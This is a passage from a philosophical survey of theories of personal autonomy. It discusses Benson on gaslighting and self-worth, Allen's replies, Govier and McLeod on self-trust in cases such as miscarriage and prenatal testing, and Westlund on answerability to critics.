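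Benson returned to gaslighting in "Feeling Crazy" (2000), a chapter in Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's edited collection on relational autonomy. He now connected self-worth with the social character of responsibility. The connection is natural, because his 1994 definition describes a person who can take part in an exchange of demands and answers. Someone who feels crazy withdraws from that exchange. As Daventry explains Benson's view, people who think they cannot identify the norms that apply to them, or act on them, stop trusting themselves to make choices, and some become paralysed or detached from their own decisions. Daventry objects that many victims of gaslighting hold themselves answerable too readily, as Paula does when she accepts the blame for the watch.

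Extending the condition to responsibility also has an awkward consequence in the case of shame. The teacher owes his colleagues an apology, and he avoids them because he cannot bear to answer for what he did. If a person is responsible only when he regards himself as competent to answer, the teacher is not responsible for avoiding them. We might well blame him less once we understand his shame, but few of us would say that it excuses him altogether. It is easier to accept that he has lost some freedom than that he is not responsible.

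### Allen's reply

Allen (2008) gives the fullest defence of content-neutral theories against the 1994 article in *Free Agency and Self-Esteem*. He defends what he calls the reflective acceptance approach, a version of Christman's view on which a person acts freely if and only if she would, on reflection, accept the process that formed her motive.

Allen begins by asking whether the doctor's wife would still accept her reasoning if she learned that her husband had misdiagnosed her. Surely she would not, because even though he was sincere, her loss of confidence would be as unwarranted and as severe as Paula's. The reflective acceptance approach would therefore count her as unfree, and Benson would have no counterexample.

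As Allen recognises, this reply may prove too much. Suppose you hear a forecast of rain and take an umbrella, but the day stays dry. Had you known the truth, you would not have reasoned as you did. If learning that one relied on a falsehood were always a ground for rejecting one's reasoning, you would have been unfree when you picked up the umbrella, which is absurd. Wilson raises the same difficulty with someone who buys a tea without knowing how much she will like it. People often make choices they would have made differently with more information, and these choices are still theirs.

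Allen answers that using one's deliberative skills on false information is different from being hindered in using them. The person with the umbrella used her skills properly on the best information available. Allen claims that the doctor's wife could hardly use hers at all, because deliberation requires some confidence that one is good at it. He traces this confidence to what the philosopher Robert Yanal called primary self-esteem, the ability to evaluate one's own abilities, character and conduct. A person whose manager unfairly criticises her work may lose confidence for a week, but if her primary self-esteem is intact, she can weigh the criticism and recover. When gaslighting damages a victim's primary self-esteem, she cannot recover in this way.

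Allen then revises the test so that we imagine the person deciding whether to accept the process after she has learned all the facts that bear on how her deliberative skills operate. Facts about the weather are not among these, so the umbrella choice remains free. The doctor's wife, however, would learn that she was competent all along, and would then reject the way she came to avoid company.

The revision departs further than Allen acknowledges from Christman, who had refused to make autonomy depend on objectively good reasons. The doctor's wife lives at a time when the leading medical opinion supports her husband. Nobody around her may be able to give her the facts that Allen's test requires, and if a stranger offered them, she would have good reason to believe the doctors instead. The test now depends on what she would accept if she knew something that perhaps nobody knew, rather than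 on what she would accept if she thought harder about her own history.

### Skills without trust

Benson replied to Allen by correspondence that the doctor's wife has no impairment that would give her reason to reject how her attitude developed. She still has her deliberative skills and has merely stopped trusting herself to use them competently.

Allen is not persuaded. He grants that she has the skills but thinks they are of little use to her. She can see to her personal needs, yet she can no longer make socially important decisions, such as whom to spend time with. She has also lost the means of regaining her confidence. If she discovered this, she would see that she "had given up on herself for no good reason", which would be an excellent reason to reject the process.

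Allen and Benson agree about much of what has happened to the doctor's wife. A pianist who has lost her nerve still knows how to play but cannot go on stage, so it is true both that her skill is intact and that she can no longer use it. Allen and Benson disagree about what makes the doctor's wife unfree. Allen thinks she is unfree because she cannot use her skills, whereas Benson thinks she is unfree because she does not regard herself as fit to use them, which would matter even if she went on using them.

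Allen's account of the damage does not fit the doctor's wife very well. He says it consists in a reluctance to take a good look at oneself, which may be true of some victims. But she might examine every flash of anger for signs of the disease, keep a diary of her moods and discuss them with her husband in the evening. She would then be evaluating her character and conduct constantly, and going wrong because she takes it for granted that she is ill. If primary self-esteem is just the ability to evaluate oneself, it is not obvious that she has lost it. Allen could reply that she cannot evaluate herself correctly, but then anyone with a badly mistaken view of herself would lack primary self-esteem, and his distinction between a false belief and a damaged ability would disappear.

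The revised test has a deeper problem. Allen says that the doctor's wife would reject the process because she would see that the proper conditions for using her skills were missing. One of these conditions is a certain confidence in herself, so she was already unfree because she lacked it, and her imagined rejection only reflects this. Allen also writes that the sense of being worthy to act is part of self-confidence, and that a person needs it to exercise practical reason. Allen thereby concedes most of what Benson wanted to show. Allen's theory still doesn't restrict what a person may prefer, but neither does Benson's. To deal with the doctor's wife, Allen has had to require a favourable view of oneself, or something that depends on it, which the original test did not mention.

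Benson is therefore right that the content-neutral theories of the time left something out, but it is less clear that he is right about what it is. Suppose that the doctor is abroad and one of the children develops a fever. His wife compares the symptoms with those of an earlier illness, decides not to wait for his return and sends for another physician, though she remains convinced that a woman in her condition should not make such decisions. On Allen's view she acts freely, because she uses her skills well. Benson's definition implies that she does not act freely, because she does not regard herself as competent to answer for what she does.

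Allen's verdict seems better here. The decision was hers, and she deserves credit for it, perhaps more than a confident woman would. Benson could reply that she must have trusted herself a little or she would have done nothing. That may be so, but if every successful decision is evidence of a sense of worthiness, only people who cannot decide lack it, and Allen's explanation in terms of blocked skills would explain their cases just as well. A more promising answer is that freedom comes in degrees. She acts more freely than when she stays away from dinner, but less freely than she would if she did not expect to be found unfit. On this answer, lack of self-worth reduces freedom without always removing it. Benson's example supports this claim better than the stronger claim that any free act requires a sense of worthiness.

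### Shame, flattery and unwelcome truths

Allen explains the effect of shame the same way he explains that of gaslighting. A person who wants to hide from others presumably wants to hide from himself as well, and so stops evaluating himself. But Allen adds that only morbid shame, out of proportion to the offence, reduces freedom. Shame can express autonomy when a person recognises a painful truth about himself and holds to it whatever others think. Allen also says that even a life of servitude can be free if someone accepts it on reflection as a calling, and gives Jesus and his followers as examples.

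Benson's definition can accommodate the point about shame. If the teacher who copied the essay tells his colleagues what he did and listens to what they think, he may be deeply ashamed and still regard himself as competent to answer for it. His shame threatens his freedom only when it convinces him that he cannot face them. Whether the shame is proportionate does not settle this, because someone may be right to be very ashamed and still be unable to face others.

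Allen takes Benson to hold that no enslaved person can act freely. He objects that Frederick Douglass turned on his master and that other slaves escaped along the Underground Railroad. These are good examples of free acts, but they do not count against Benson's comparison, which concerns slaves who had lost or never gained respect for their own dignity, as Douglass evidently had not. Allen himself thinks such acts were rare because slavery usually destroyed its victims' confidence in their ability to direct their lives, but he cites no historical evidence for this. Few slaves escaped, but patrols and punishments would explain that even if most slaves never doubted their own competence.

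Allen adds the case of flattery, which Benson does not discuss. Flattery gives a person false beliefs about his character, looks or abilities, but it may not harm his freedom at first, as long as he can still revise his picture of himself. Allen thinks the danger is that the flattered person comes to depend on praise. He then loses the desire to reconsider himself, and his ability to do so gradually weakens from lack of use. Allen describes a supervisor who gets an unpleasant job done by regularly telling an insecure employee that he is the only one in the department who can do it properly. If the employee understood what was going on, he would reject the process that led him to take on the work. Allen also thinks that people can flatter themselves, and that hubris may come from this.

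Unlike Benson's account, Allen's covers this case. The employee does not feel unworthy, and he probably feels more competent than ever and would gladly explain why the job falls to him. Benson's definition has no upper limit, so a person can satisfy it by thinking far too well of himself. Primary self-esteem is an ability to evaluate oneself, so it can fail through overestimation as well as underestimation. Benson may fairly say that the employee meets the self-worth condition and is unfree for some other reason, such as manipulation. But then losing self-worth is only one of several ways other people can interfere with a person's view of herself, and a complete theory would have to explain what they have in common.

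In Allen's last example, a person has real faults and admits them, and someone keeps pointing them out, suggesting that she can do nothing about them. She may end up as incapable of evaluating herself as the victim of a lie. The example is a problem for the idea that gaslighting victims need only learn the truth, since she already knows her faults. She would have to learn that she might correct them, or that the constant reminders have worn down her judgment. If the faults can't be corrected, she could learn only the second, and it is hard to say whether knowing it would lead her to reject the process or merely depress her further. Benson can describe what is wrong without settling this, since he can say that she has come to think nothing she could say on her own behalf would count.

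### Friedrich the hermit

Finally, Allen attacks Benson's claim that freedom has a social component. Benson thought that on earlier theories other people affect our freedom only incidentally, by influencing our capacities, and that his own theory made the connection closer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly classifies his view as one on which autonomy consists partly in relations to others.

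Allen's counterexample is Friedrich, who has come to believe that he is a hopeless misfit, unworthy of any social contact, and decides to become a hermit. He doesn't think he could explain this to anyone. But he can still measure his conduct and character against his ideals. He had also resolved earlier to withdraw from society if the people around him ever became intolerable, so he is now doing what he once meant to do. Allen concludes that to be free, a person needs to be able to answer to himself but not to others.

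The case is persuasive, but it combines two descriptions of Friedrich with different implications. In the first, he has a rule of his own and thinks other people are too unlike him to understand it. He resembles the Quaker in court, who does not expect to convince the magistrate. Benson's definition counts this Friedrich as free, since it refers to demands that he himself thinks appropriate, and he need not see his neighbours' incomprehension as such a demand. In the second, he believes that people would be right to expect an account from him and that he is not fit to give one. He is then very close to the doctor's wife, who also feels unworthy of company and avoids it, and whom Allen counts as unfree. If we find Friedrich free, it is probably because we are thinking of the first description.

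Allen is right, though, that the social component is slighter than it first appears. Friedrich could meet Benson's definition while living on a mountain and never speaking to anyone again, even if nobody respected him, listened to him or knew that he existed. He only has to regard himself as able to answer a questioner whose questions he thinks fair. The definition mentions other people in describing this attitude, but whether he has it depends entirely on him.

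## Self-trust: Govier in 1993 and McLeod in 2002

In *Self-Trust, Autonomy, and Self-Esteem* (1993), published a year before Benson's article on self-worth, Trudy Govier argued that a person cannot govern or respect herself unless she trusts herself. Carolyn McLeod, a philosopher who studies reproductive medicine, developed the idea in a 2002 book. Benson's doctor's wife lacks self-trust as well as self-worth, since she will not act on her own opinion of whether she can behave at a dinner. But Benson's definition sets no limit on how well a person may think of herself, whereas people can misplace trust, as when they hire the wrong builder or suspect an honest one. A theory of self-trust therefore has to explain what happens to a person's autonomy when she trusts herself too much or too little.

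### From trusting others to trusting oneself

According to Pinto (2013), in *Govier on Trust*, Govier understood trust in other people as an attitude made up of beliefs and feelings, which brings expectations about the other person's motives and competence. Parents who leave a toddler with a neighbour expect her to mean well and to know what to do if the child chokes. They are willing to depend on her, and they accept that she could let them down. They also tend to see what she does in a favourable light, so if the child comes home with a bruise, they tend to suppose the child fell. Trust comes in degrees and varies with the task. In Govier's example, we trust someone to deliver a parcel but hesitate to trust them with a computer repair. Trust usually has some evidence behind it, though Govier thought its expectations "go further than strict induction would warrant".

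Each of these elements has a counterpart in self-trust. Suppose a woman decides to leave a secure office job and train as a nurse. If she trusts herself, she believes that she wants this for decent reasons, not to spite her manager, and that she has thought it through competently. She is willing to depend on her decision, so she hands in her notice without first asking her sister to approve. She accepts that she will suffer if she has misjudged. When her first hospital placement goes badly, she treats it as an ordinary bad week, not as proof that she was a fool. On Govier's view, she can still take advice, because trusting oneself leaves room for trusting others.

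Self-trust may seem an odd idea, since trust normally holds between two people. In *Self-trust and self-confidence*, Carr describes two ways of finding two parties within one person. The person can be seen as a collection of interests that may conflict, which Carr takes to be Govier's picture, or as a series of earlier and later selves. Suppose a woman drives off on holiday, remembers locking the door, and goes back to make sure. On the first picture, the part of her that wants certainty doubts the work of the part that looks after the house. On the second, the woman in the car doubts the woman who turned the key. Govier's argument about autonomy does not seem to depend on either picture, only on the fact that people sometimes act on their own judgment and sometimes cannot bring themselves to.

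### Why reflection needs trust

Some of Govier's examples are victims of sexual violence. She drew on Doris Brothers's 1982 dissertation about disturbances of trust in victims of rape and incest, who may come to doubt their own judgment as well as other people. Suppose a woman accepts a lift home from a colleague because he seems kind, and he rapes her. She may conclude that she cannot tell who is dangerous. A child whose uncle abuses her may also come to doubt her judgment if everyone describes him as loving, since her sense that something is wrong conflicts with what they say.

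Suppose that a neighbour of twenty years offers the woman a lift. She can reflect on the offer as well as anyone. She knows that he has often driven her children to school, that nobody has ever complained about him and that the buses have stopped, all of which are reasons to accept. But she also reasoned that she should accept the colleague's offer, and she has no confidence that her reasoning works any better now. Govier argues that critical reflection is useless to a person who cannot rely on its results. Frankfurt and Christman ask what a person concludes, or would conclude, about her desires, and they assume that she would give the conclusion some weight.

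Doubt about oneself is also harder to settle than doubt about others. Pinto reports that Govier, in a later book, distinguished implicit trust, which we give by default until something makes us pause, from reflective trust, which we give after consideration. If you doubt a friend's story, you can look at her record and decide whether to believe her. The woman who doubts her own judgment has to use that same judgment to assess her own record. She can ask other people, but then she has to judge whose word to take.

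Tanesini (2019), in *Virtuous and Vicious Intellectual Self-Trust*, gives an argument about inquiry that supports Govier's point without appealing to trauma. If you wonder whether you have enough evidence for a claim, you can deliberate about it, but then you must decide whether you have deliberated long enough, and so on without end. Something other than deliberation has to stop the process. Tanesini thinks it is often a feeling, such as certainty or ease, and she holds that intellectual self-trust requires a disposition to have such feelings, reliance on one's faculties and skills, and confidence in one's will power. Feelings of certainty and ease are useful but easy to manipulate. Claims that are easy to take in tend to feel true, and just changing the print size or background colour can make a claim easier to take in.

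One of Tanesini's examples also reveals a gap in Govier's argument. A woman heading for the airport keeps checking her bag for her passport. She distinctly remembers seeing it there and believes that her memory is reliable, but she still feels anxious. Tanesini imagines that the woman resolves to stop checking and succeeds, although the anxiety continues. She now relies on her memory without fully trusting herself. In the same way, the woman whose colleague raped her might accept the neighbour's lift with her heart pounding, and she would then be acting on the result of her reflection. Govier's argument establishes that a person must be able to depend on her own conclusions, but not that she must also think well of her own motives, which is part of what Govier means by self-trust.

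A defender of Govier can reply that nobody could live like this for long. Tanesini does not know whether people with such compulsions can ignore their feelings, and a person who had to force herself through every decision would have little energy left for anything else. Someone who occasionally overrides her doubts is not a counterexample to Govier's claim that "core" self-trust is essential for functioning as an autonomous human being.

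### Self-respect, self-esteem and too much trust

Govier connected self-trust with self-respect and self-esteem, and returned to these topics in two chapters of *Dilemmas of Trust* (1998). Self-respect, roughly, is treating oneself as someone whose interests and opinions count, and self-esteem is thinking well of oneself. According to Carr, Govier held that self-trust is necessary for self-respect and sufficient for self-esteem. If so, people who trust themselves always have self-esteem but may still lack self-respect.

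A burglar who is sure of his skill but despises himself lacks self-trust in Govier's sense, which includes a positive view of one's own motives, so he is not a counterexample to her claim about self-esteem. Her claim about self-respect is harder to defend. The woman who no longer trusts her judgment of men may still insist that the police treat her decently and that her attacker stand trial. If self-respect is an appreciation of one's equal rights, which Hill found missing in the Deferential Wife, then this woman has it. Govier's claim is more plausible if self-respect also involves taking one's own opinions seriously.

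The Deferential Wife may trust herself completely. She means well, runs a household competently, and acts on her decisions without fretting. But she doesn't think her interests count as much as her husband's. Since self-trust doesn't guarantee self-respect, Govier's condition on autonomy gives no reason to call her non-autonomous.

Govier also did not think that more self-trust is always better. In a passage quoted by Carr, she observed that a person may have more confidence in her character and capacities than "past experience and evidence would warrant". Carr also worries that self-trust can strengthen the resolve of a murderer or a tyrant, in whom self-distrust would be far better. But neither point implies that people who trust themselves too much are less autonomous, since a tyrant who never doubts himself may be in full control of his own life. Govier's condition for autonomy sets a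 minimum level of self-trust, and McLeod added an upper limit.

### McLeod's patients

McLeod (1999) first set out her theory in a doctoral thesis at Dalhousie University, which combined sketches of several women's experiences with her own observations from a clinical practicum in reproductive medicine. She used them to answer the worry that trust needs two people, arguing that many of the women had feelings toward themselves analogous to those people have toward others they trust or distrust. She took her picture of trust between people mainly from the philosophers Annette Baier and Karen Jones. McLeod and Susan Sherwin brought self-trust into the debate about oppression and medical care in *Relational Autonomy, Self-Trust, and Health Care for Patients Who Are Oppressed* (2000). McLeod's book *Self-Trust and Reproductive Autonomy* (2002) discusses cases of miscarriage, infertility treatment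 and prenatal diagnosis.

McLeod understands self-trust as optimism about one's own competence and moral integrity. In a review of the book, Constance Perry (2003) describes self-trust as an emotion of optimism that one will act consistently with one's own moral integrity. For example, a doctor might offer a pregnant woman a test for a genetic condition. To trust herself, she needs to be optimistic that she can understand the risks and that, whatever the result, she will do what she thinks is right and not simply what her family expects.

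The reference to integrity separates self-trust from self-confidence. Carr describes a teenager who plans to lie to her parents about her drug use and worries that she won't be convincing. More confidence might make her a better liar, but it would not make her trust herself in McLeod's sense. In Carr's own account, self-confidence mainly links an intention to the action that carries it out, while self-trust operates earlier, when a person forms an intention from a desire.

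Integrity also helps to explain why McLeod can model self-trust on trust between people. Tanesini observes that if your memory fails, you may regret relying on it, but it would make no sense to resent it. If you break a commitment to yourself, however, you may well feel that you have betrayed yourself. Govier's broader notion of competence includes things like memory, whose failures can only be disappointing, but a person who gives up her principles under pressure has let herself down much as a friend might.

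In one of McLeod's cases, Anna grieved after a miscarriage, but her grief got no uptake. An emotion gets uptake when other people respond to it as making sense in the circumstances. People can withhold uptake without contradicting anyone, for example by changing the subject, saying that miscarriages are common, or assuring a woman that she can try again.

McLeod's theory explains how this could damage Anna's trust in herself. As Perry reports, McLeod thinks that we judge how reliable our self-trust is partly by other people's responses. If those responses keep conflicting with a person's own value judgments, she may assume that her judgments are wrong. Anna's grief involves the judgment that she has lost something of great value. If nobody treats it that way, she may wonder whether she is exaggerating, and then whether her feelings are a good guide to anything else. Unlike the doctor's wife,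 Anna has not been misdiagnosed, and she need not have been told anything false about herself. Allen's approach to the doctor's wife, which asks what she would think if she learned the facts about her own abilities, therefore fits Anna less well.

*Women's experiences with the healthcare system during and after a late miscarriage*, a synthesis of qualitative studies, suggests that responses of this kind are familiar. Many of the women felt that they did not get the care they needed while grieving. One asked where she could find professional help and learned that there was none. Another felt that the staff saw her as an ordinary case, like someone with appendicitis or a burnt leg, and pointed out that a leg will heal. Yet she does not seem to have doubted herself, and seems quite sure that the staff had misunderstood what had happened to her. Lack of uptake may lead a grieving woman to distrust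 her feelings or to distrust the hospital. Which happens may depend on how much she trusted herself before and whether anyone else in her life takes her grief seriously.

McLeod argues that health-care providers have a duty to reduce the barriers to women's self-trust, as part of their duty to respect patients' autonomy. This goes beyond informed consent as usually understood, in which a doctor explains the options, checks that the patient understands and leaves the decision to her. A doctor could do all this in Anna's next pregnancy without changing her belief that her feelings are a poor guide. According to Perry, McLeod wants professionals to point out patients' inaccurate beliefs and to guide those who distrust themselves through decisions in a way that builds self-trust. McLeod grants that changing the culture of medicine would do more good than improving the care of individual patients.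 In Anna's case, a nurse could start more simply, by saying that she was sorry and asking Anna how she was coping.

Perry thinks these recommendations hold despite a bias in the book, which she says presents assisted reproduction and prenatal testing as almost always oppressive and harmful to women. She worries mainly that this will put off the obstetricians and fertility specialists whom McLeod hopes to persuade. But the bias could also affect how they apply the theory, since a doctor who shared it might take a patient's calm decision to have fertility treatment as a sign that oppression had distorted her trust in herself.

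### Two patients

According to Perry, McLeod holds that self-trust and self-distrust support autonomy when a person has the right amount of them, and harm it when she has too much or too little.

Suppose a patient promised herself before each of four rounds of fertility treatment that it would be the last, and is now borrowing money for a fifth, certain that she will stop afterwards. She passes Frankfurt's test because she has the will she wants, and Christman's because she sees nothing to resent in how she came to want a child. She will gladly explain herself to anyone who asks, so she also has the sense of worthiness that Benson requires. But she does not meet McLeod's condition, because she trusts her resolve more than her record supports.

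McLeod can reasonably say that the patient has less control over her life than she thinks, partly because she trusts herself too much. It isn't obvious that this makes her less autonomous, since people often act freely on false beliefs, like Allen's person with the umbrella. But the patient's false belief is about her own resolve, which is one of the powers by which a person governs herself. She thinks she is choosing one more round. Judging by her record, she is more likely to be starting a series with no end in sight, which she might well refuse if she saw it that way.

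The same patient might do better if she distrusted herself. Tanesini recounts that the Italian poet Giacomo Leopardi, as a small boy, wanted his tutors to bind him to his chair. He had no doubts about his intellect, but he didn't trust himself to stay put. The patient could similarly ask her sister to look after her savings, or agree on a limit with the clinic in advance. Her distrust would then help her do what she has decided. This makes sense of the claim that justified distrust supports autonomy, which sounds paradoxical if autonomy requires self-trust.

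McLeod's own example of underconfidence is a woman who distrusts her ability to make complicated medical decisions because the people around her have always told her that uneducated women cannot make them. She may be bad at making them, perhaps because others have always decided for her. According to McLeod, the woman's distrust may then be well grounded, since it accurately reflects her current abilities, but it is still unjustified, because the messages that produced it are inaccurate.

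Suppose the woman understands the doctor's explanation of a prenatal test and asks good questions, but then asks him to decide for her. She trusts herself too little, and it may help her to hear how much she has understood. Now suppose she really does get lost in the figures. If she concludes that people like her should leave such things to doctors, the accuracy of her self-doubt does nothing for her autonomy. She might instead ask the doctor to explain it again with a drawing, or to let her bring her daughter along. Her opinion of her skill with figures is equally low in both cases, but when she asks for help, she still trusts herself to know what matters to her, which she can't learn from the figures.

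Self-distrust is compatible with autonomy only if it is limited. Carr points out that unlimited self-distrust would undermine itself, because a person who distrusted everything about herself would have to distrust her own distrust. He therefore confines self-distrust to particular abilities and projects. Govier's idea of core self-trust similarly implies that a person can doubt her arithmetic or her resolve as long as she still trusts herself enough to decide what to do about these weaknesses.

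McLeod's example also raises the question of whether the source of a person's distrust matters to her autonomy. Another woman might have the same trouble with figures but have found this out by trying. Her distrust is justified, yet when the doctor asks for a decision she is in much the same position as the woman in McLeod's example. The source seems to matter more for how to treat a woman fairly than for whether she governs herself now. Perry values McLeod's distinction partly because it reveals ways of improving self-trust. A woman who doubts herself because of false messages may be able to do far more than she thinks, and the people who keep repeating the messages are partly to blame for her doubts.

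Other people can also find it hard to judge whether someone's self-trust is justified. Oppression distorts the responses against which people check their self-trust, as well as the judgment of those who respond. A pregnant woman who refuses a test that everyone recommends may seem overconfident to them, much as Anna's grief may have seemed excessive. A doctor can check the woman's competence by asking her to explain in her own words what the test would reveal and what she risks by refusing it. There is no similar check on her integrity, and a doctor who thinks she is making a mistake is badly placed to assess it.

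### Arrogance, timidity and servility

Tanesini's account suggests that how much people trust themselves is only part of what matters. She calls well-placed self-trust "confident optimism" and contrasts it with arrogant, timid and servile forms. Arrogant people are opinionated and take little notice of criticism. Timid people are often unsure what they think and unwilling to defend an opinion. Servile people are just as unsure and adopt the views of others uncritically.

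Drawing on psychological research, Tanesini traces these differences to people's self-esteem. People with secure self-esteem can attend to the question they are trying to answer, while those whose self-esteem is defensive or damaged attend to their own vulnerability instead. For example, an arrogant patient who receives a worrying scan looks for reasons to dismiss the radiologist, because he cannot bear to think of himself as ill. A timid patient puts off forming a view, and a servile one agrees with whichever doctor spoke last. A patient with confident optimism asks what the scan shows, perhaps gets a second opinion, and makes up her mind. She knows she may be wrong but isn't preoccupied by it, which fits Govier's view that trusting oneself involves accepting that one is vulnerable.

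Tanesini also notes that an arrogant person may be right about his abilities by luck. A patient who dismisses his doctors out of vanity might happen to know more about his rare disease than they do. His self-trust matches his knowledge, but he would trust himself just as much if he knew nothing. In McLeod's terms, his trust is well grounded but unjustified, like the distrust of the uneducated woman who does get lost in the figures.

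But Tanesini is writing about what makes someone a good inquirer, and it takes a further argument to draw conclusions about autonomy. That argument is easy to make for servility, since someone who takes over other people's views without question is hardly governing herself. Arrogance is less clear, because the arrogant patient decides for himself, though badly, and a content-neutral theorist may say that he has a fault that autonomous people can have. If we think he is less autonomous, it is probably because he does not realise that fear is driving his judgment, and Christman's ban on self-deception may already cover that.

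*Self‐Trust, Social Roles, and Autonomy*, a recent article in the *Journal of Social Philosophy*, supports McLeod's view that too much self-trust can undermine autonomy, just as too little can. The article also relates self-trust to social roles. We often trust other people in their roles, as when a patient trusts a stranger because he is her anaesthetist. People can trust themselves in a role too, so a woman might trust herself as an accountant but not as a mother. This may help explain how someone like Anna could keep making sound decisions at work while doubting everything she feels about her pregnancy. People at work treat her as an accountant, but if nobody treats her as someone who has lost a child, she has nothing outside herself to support her trust in her response to the loss.

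### A means of reflecting or a part of autonomy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes both Govier and McLeod as weak substantive theorists because they require moral attitudes to oneself. This fits McLeod better than Govier. Govier starts from critical reflection and argues that a person needs self-trust to make use of it. A person also needs sleep and a working memory for this, and a theory of autonomy can admit that without taking on values. A content-neutral theorist can likewise accept self-trust as a merely causal condition, as Friedman does.

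*Barriers to Self-Rule*, a thesis from McMaster University, develops this reply. It starts from Meyers's skills theory of autonomy and argues that a person who lacks self-trust cannot use the skills successfully. It then uses Miranda Fricker's work on epistemic injustice, the wrong done to people in their capacity as knowers, to explain how oppression undermines self-trust. A woman whose opinions others routinely dismiss may stop relying on them herself. On this account, oppression makes people less autonomous by damaging their skills, and we can explain this without building values into autonomy.

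The anxious traveller who has made herself stop checking for her passport reflects well and acts on her conclusions, although she does not trust herself. If self-trust matters only because it makes reflection effective, as on this reading of Govier, then the traveller is autonomous, because her reflection is effective without it. To deny this, one must hold that self-trust is part of autonomy itself, and Govier's argument gives no reason to do so. Govier's definition of self-trust includes a positive view of one's own motives, which suggests that she may have had this stronger claim in mind, but it needs a separate argument.

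McLeod's condition is harder to fit into a content-neutral theory. The overconfident fertility patient reflects and acts on her conclusions without difficulty, so if her autonomy suffers, the reason cannot be that she is unable to use her skills. A content-neutral theorist might add that people must have accurate beliefs about their own abilities. That would be stricter than Christman's requirement, which rules out self-deception but allows honest mistakes, though it would still be neutral about what people want. But McLeod also requires optimism about one's moral integrity. An autonomous person must see herself as someone who can be relied on to do what she thinks is right. This is a moral attitude, so requiring it makes McLeod's theory substantive. The theory is only weakly substantive because it does not tell anyone what to choose. A woman who trusts herself may accept a prenatal test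 or refuse it.

This depends on what integrity means. If it means being true to one's own values, as Perry's summary suggests, then Carr's tyrant may have it. His optimism that he will stick to his principles may be justified, since he always has. Someone who rejects this could say that integrity requires being true to sound values, but then the theory would deny autonomy to people because of what they value, as strong substantive theories do. The choice between these two meanings is more uncomfortable in the case of the student who measures her worth by "the right look", because we have less reason to condemn her than to condemn the tyrant. She may be optimistic that she will live up to her standard, and her record may support that optimism. McLeod could call her self-trust unjustified only by finding fault with the standard.

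## Authority to answer for oneself: Benson, Westlund and Mackenzie, 2003 to 2014

In 1994 Benson required free agents to regard themselves as competent to answer for their conduct, but it was not obvious why a favourable opinion of oneself should make an action one's own. In his 2005 chapter "Taking Ownership: Authority and Voice in Autonomous Agency", he answered that a person makes an action her own by claiming the authority to speak for it, which she cannot do while she thinks herself unfit to have that authority. Andrea Westlund had proposed a related idea in 2003, that a person governs herself only if she holds herself answerable to critics. Catriona Mackenzie argued in 2008 that a person's authority over her own life depends on recognition by others.

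### Taking ownership

According to Pisani (2024, *The Communicative Dimension of Personal Autonomy*), Benson rejects theories like Frankfurt's, which count an action as the agent's own if it fits what she cares about or would endorse. For Benson, an action is the agent's own if she puts herself in the position of answering for it if anyone criticises it, whether or not it expresses her values.

A nurse who reports a colleague for drinking on duty may not know whether loyalty or safety matters more to her. She still takes ownership of the report if she treats it as hers to explain. Benson thinks the agent is the right person to explain an action because criticism of it is aimed at whoever performed it. Other nurses can guess why she made the report, but if the colleague is angry and wants an explanation, the demand is addressed to her.

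The authority to answer comes from the agent herself. Benson compares this with letting your partner deal with the builders and paying whatever he agrees to, which gives him authority without your saying so. Similarly, a person usually authorises herself just by treating her own account of what she did as one that counts. The doctor's wife, whose trusted husband mistakenly convinced her that she was unstable, can no longer do this because she sees her own reasons as symptoms. Her loss of self-worth matters because it stops her from claiming the authority on which ownership of her actions depends.

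Pisani objects that this makes autonomy a mere reaction to other people. Many decisions, including important ones, never meet any criticism, and the ability to answer for them does not by itself make them one's own. Benson can reply that he means potential criticism, and that the nurse can already regard the report as hers to defend while she writes it. But he also counts people as autonomous if they have the ability to take ownership and regularly use it, and Pisani's objection applies to any action that such a person does not take ownership of.

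Another of Pisani's objections is harder to meet. Suppose a man gives money to his church because the pastor has worn him down, and a year later he defends the gift to his daughter. Benson accepts that a past action can become autonomous in this way, which Pisani finds contrary to what autonomy means. It seems more natural to say that the man governs himself now in standing by the gift but did not when he made it, since answering for an action shows where a person stands now and cannot change what moved him at the time.

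As in 1994, whether a person meets Benson's condition depends on her own attitude and not on how others treat her. An engineer whose colleagues ignore her reports meets it if she still regards herself as the right person to defend them. She would not meet it if her colleagues consulted her about everything but she was privately convinced that she was a fraud. Years of neglect might wear down her self-regard, and years of being consulted might restore it, but these are only causal effects.

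### Two women who accept subordination

Westlund developed her theory in "Selflessness and Responsibility for Self" (2003) and "Rethinking Relational Autonomy" (2009). A 2011 online symposium on the later article included comments by Christman, Stoljar, James Rocha and Benson (*Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy*, Benson 2011).

According to Stoljar's comment, Westlund was partly replying to Michael Bratman. Bratman holds that people govern themselves when they act on settled policies about their desires, because such policies tie a person's life together over time. But Westlund thinks that if a woman who is depressed about her weight adopts a strict exercise policy and keeps to it for years, our natural reaction is "That's the depression speaking, not you!"

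Westlund says much the same about people whose deference is "deep". When asked why she defers to her husband, a deeply deferential wife answers that he thinks it best. When asked why his opinion should settle the matter, she says what he thinks about that. All her reasons for deferring are themselves deferential, so a critic never reaches any view of hers.

Westlund concludes that an autonomous person must be disposed to hold herself answerable to outside criticism of the commitments that guide her actions. She need not have examined every desire she acts on, and she need not win the argument. She does not owe reasons to everyone who demands them, and some of the critics she answers may be imaginary.

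The 2009 article illustrates the condition with two women who belong to a fundamentalist religious community and accept a subordinate place in it. Only one is ready to respond to other people's criticisms, even if they don't convince her. If her sister asks why she gave up her job, she might describe what the community gives her, admit that she misses the work, and worry about what her choice means for her daughters. The other woman thinks the question is for her husband or the preacher to answer. Westlund counts only the woman who responds as autonomous. Marina Oshana, a strong substantive theorist, would count neither, because she thinks that a person under others' control does not govern herself, however she came to be there. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* traces how Westlund and Oshana reach conflicting verdicts on one such case, Oshana's "Taliban woman".

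Stoljar pointed out that the two women do not differ in authenticity, since each regards her religion as essential to who she is. Westlund accepted this in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar* (Westlund 2011) and concluded that autonomy and authenticity do not always go together. This is a considerable concession, because most theories of autonomy had been attempts to explain what makes a desire a person's own.

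Christman suggested that Westlund had instead described a competence, the ability to assess one's reasons properly. Westlund replied that a deeply deferential person may have that ability. Such a person might be a barrister who could argue either side of the case about her marriage but does not expect herself to. An answerable person feels that she owes others a response, as a requirement she places on herself.

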